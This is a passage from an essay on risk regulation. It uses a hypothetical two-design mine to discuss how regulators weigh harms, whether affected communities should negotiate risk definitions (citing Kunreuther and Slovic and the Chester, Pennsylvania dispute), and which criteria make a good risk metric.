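The regulator can ask people for their weights or infer them from what people do. Asking works best with small questions, such as how many extra injuries would be as bad as one extra death. Fischhoff described how analysts combine the answers into the overall judgement that a person would supposedly reach with unlimited mental capacity. The drawback is that people have to answer a great many formal, precise questions.

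The regulator could avoid the questions by inferring the weights from behaviour, such as how much extra pay miners accept for more dangerous work, as economists do when they estimate the value of a statistical life. But Laird pointed out that people are much more likely to be under economic compulsion when they take a risky job than when they take up a risky hobby. If the mine is the only large employer in the valley, low danger pay may reflect the shortage of other jobs more than the miners' indifference to danger. Fischhoff warned that policies based on such behaviour carry today's inequities into the future.

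People also disagree about which harms belong in the index. Lathrop, in *Evaluating Technological Risk*, listed the possibility of catastrophe, equity and the degree of control among the factors to include. Fischhoff would have considered worry too, since a feared hazard takes up people's time and causes stress even if no accident happens. The analyst has to choose between the worry people feel and the worry they would feel if they knew the best available evidence. Counting actual worry penalises a technology for unjustified fears and rewards one that has escaped public attention, but counting only informed worry leaves out real stress.

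### Negotiating the definition

Kunreuther and Slovic argued that no single attribute defines risk in every decision, so the people affected should help decide which attributes count. They compared risk to a game. Games have no one feature in common, such as opponents or a time limit, and the players need to agree on the rules. In the mine case, miners, neighbours and coal buyers would discuss which rows belong in the table before an analyst filled it in.

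The National Academies' *Judgment in the Risk Decision Process* describes a dispute of this kind in Chester, Pennsylvania, a largely poor and African American city of about 40,000. Chester already had two oil refineries, a trash incinerator and several contaminated sites when a company proposed a plant to clean polluted soil. State officials planned to estimate how much risk the new plant would add. Community representatives objected that the city already had more than its share of pollution, and the regional office of the US Environmental Protection Agency agreed to assess the total risk from all sources. This was a different question, because the added risk could be small even if the total was large.

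Leaving local people out can delay or stop a project. Kunreuther and Slovic reported that in California in the 1980s, strong opposition caused 28 of 34 proposed solid-waste incinerators to be cancelled or postponed. Some American states tried to overrule local governments, but lawsuits and the threat to politicians' re-election often stopped them. Kunreuther and Slovic favoured guidelines that let a community investigate a proposed facility, negotiate its terms and refuse it. They wrote that such principles had helped a number of siting efforts succeed. Those successes are evidence that participation can produce an agreement to build a facility, but they don't show that the parties chose a good measure of its danger.

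For the mine, the parties might agree on a limit for each miner's risk and then choose the design with the fewest deaths per ton among those that meet it. American rules for rocket launches similarly limit both expected casualties and the risk to any one person. A limit of 1.5 deaths per thousand miners a year would exclude design A, so the regulator would license B. With a limit of 2.5, both designs would qualify and the regulator would license A. The parties would still have to argue about the limit, but they could discuss how much danger a miner should face instead of which denominator is correct.

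Negotiation also raises the question of who takes part. Under design B, the mine would employ 1,100 more people, who have a strong interest in the decision but whose identities nobody knows yet. A well-organised group can also get the measure it prefers by turning up to more meetings. Selecting participants at random is one way round this. Researchers in Germany collected nine interest groups' criteria for judging energy policy and rated four energy scenarios against them. Randomly chosen citizens weighted the criteria after a four-day seminar, and most preferred moderate scenarios that gave high priority to saving energy. The interest groups thus influenced which harms the index covered, but not how much each one counted.

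### Expected deaths as an objective core

Many analysts reject the comparison with a game. On the traditional view, which Kunreuther and Slovic take from the philosophers Dean and Thompson, risk consists of the probability of an event and its consequences. Whether people chose the risk or dread it may affect how they feel about it, but does not determine whether it is a risk, just as an eye's colour does not determine whether it is an eye.

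The US Supreme Court justice Stephen Breyer thought that public misperceptions and a poor grasp of numbers led the government to spend heavily on negligible risks and to set inconsistent standards. He therefore proposed that a small group of experienced civil servants make risk regulation more uniform.

The traditional view is right that the miners can't lower the expected deaths for design B by voting for it. If the estimate of 1.5 is wrong, so is every figure for B that depends on it. A standard measure also makes it harder for each party to pick the measure that suits its case. Kunreuther and Slovic themselves accepted that the dangers are real and that technical analysis is vital. But they argued that such analysis can't resolve conflicts over values or make up for distrust. They also argued that more science would probably make such disputes worse, though they gave little evidence for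 this.

But ranking the two designs by expected deaths isn't neutral. Someone has to decide whose deaths to include, and including the displaced workers could reverse the order. Counting deaths isn't neutral about age either, as the dispute over the "senior death discount" showed. The estimate of who dies under each design is objective, and every party needs it, which is a good reason to include experts in the negotiation. But their usual practice of equating risk with yearly deaths is a choice of measure like any other.

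### Criteria for a good measure

Johansen and Rausand (2014), in *Foundations and choice of risk metrics*, proposed 11 criteria for evaluating risk metrics, covering informative, ethical and analytic issues. They call metrics "instrumental definitions of risk", so choosing a metric means choosing what "risk" will mean for a particular purpose. They intended the criteria to help analysts, decision-makers and affected people discuss the options together. A related doctoral thesis, *Risk assessment in risk-informed decision-making* (2014), also presents criteria as an aid to discussion and says its methods need further testing.

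An informative measure has to show the difference that people care about, and this requirement can rule out some measures or limit their use. NTNU points out that the fatal accident rate doesn't distinguish accidents that kill one person from accidents that kill many, so a regulator who is worried about disasters can't rely on it alone. Localized individual risk can't show how many neighbours of a mine would die, because it would be the same for a mine beside 10 houses as for one beside 1,000.

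One analytic issue is how well the measure can be estimated. The Society for Risk Analysis (2015) includes reliability and validity among its requirements for scientific risk studies. Roughly, a reliable method gives similar results when different analysts apply it, and a valid one measures what it is supposed to measure. The chance of a disaster is hard to estimate well. Mine A has a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a 20-death accident, and mine B has a 98 percent chance, so a clean record would hardly distinguish the designs. The figures would have to come from models, and two competent analysts could easily disagree by a factor of five. That is a reason to report the disaster estimate with its uncertainty, but not to leave it out, because a harm can be serious even if it is hard to measure.

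Ethical issues are the hardest to turn into a test. A criterion can require the analyst to show how the danger is distributed, which would rule out a report that gave only deaths per ton, but it can't settle how much an unequal distribution matters. Deaths per ton and deaths per miner are about equally reliable, because they use the same deaths and the regulator can count tons and miners about equally well. To choose between the designs, the regulator has to decide whether saving 0.7 lives a year justifies doubling the danger to each miner.
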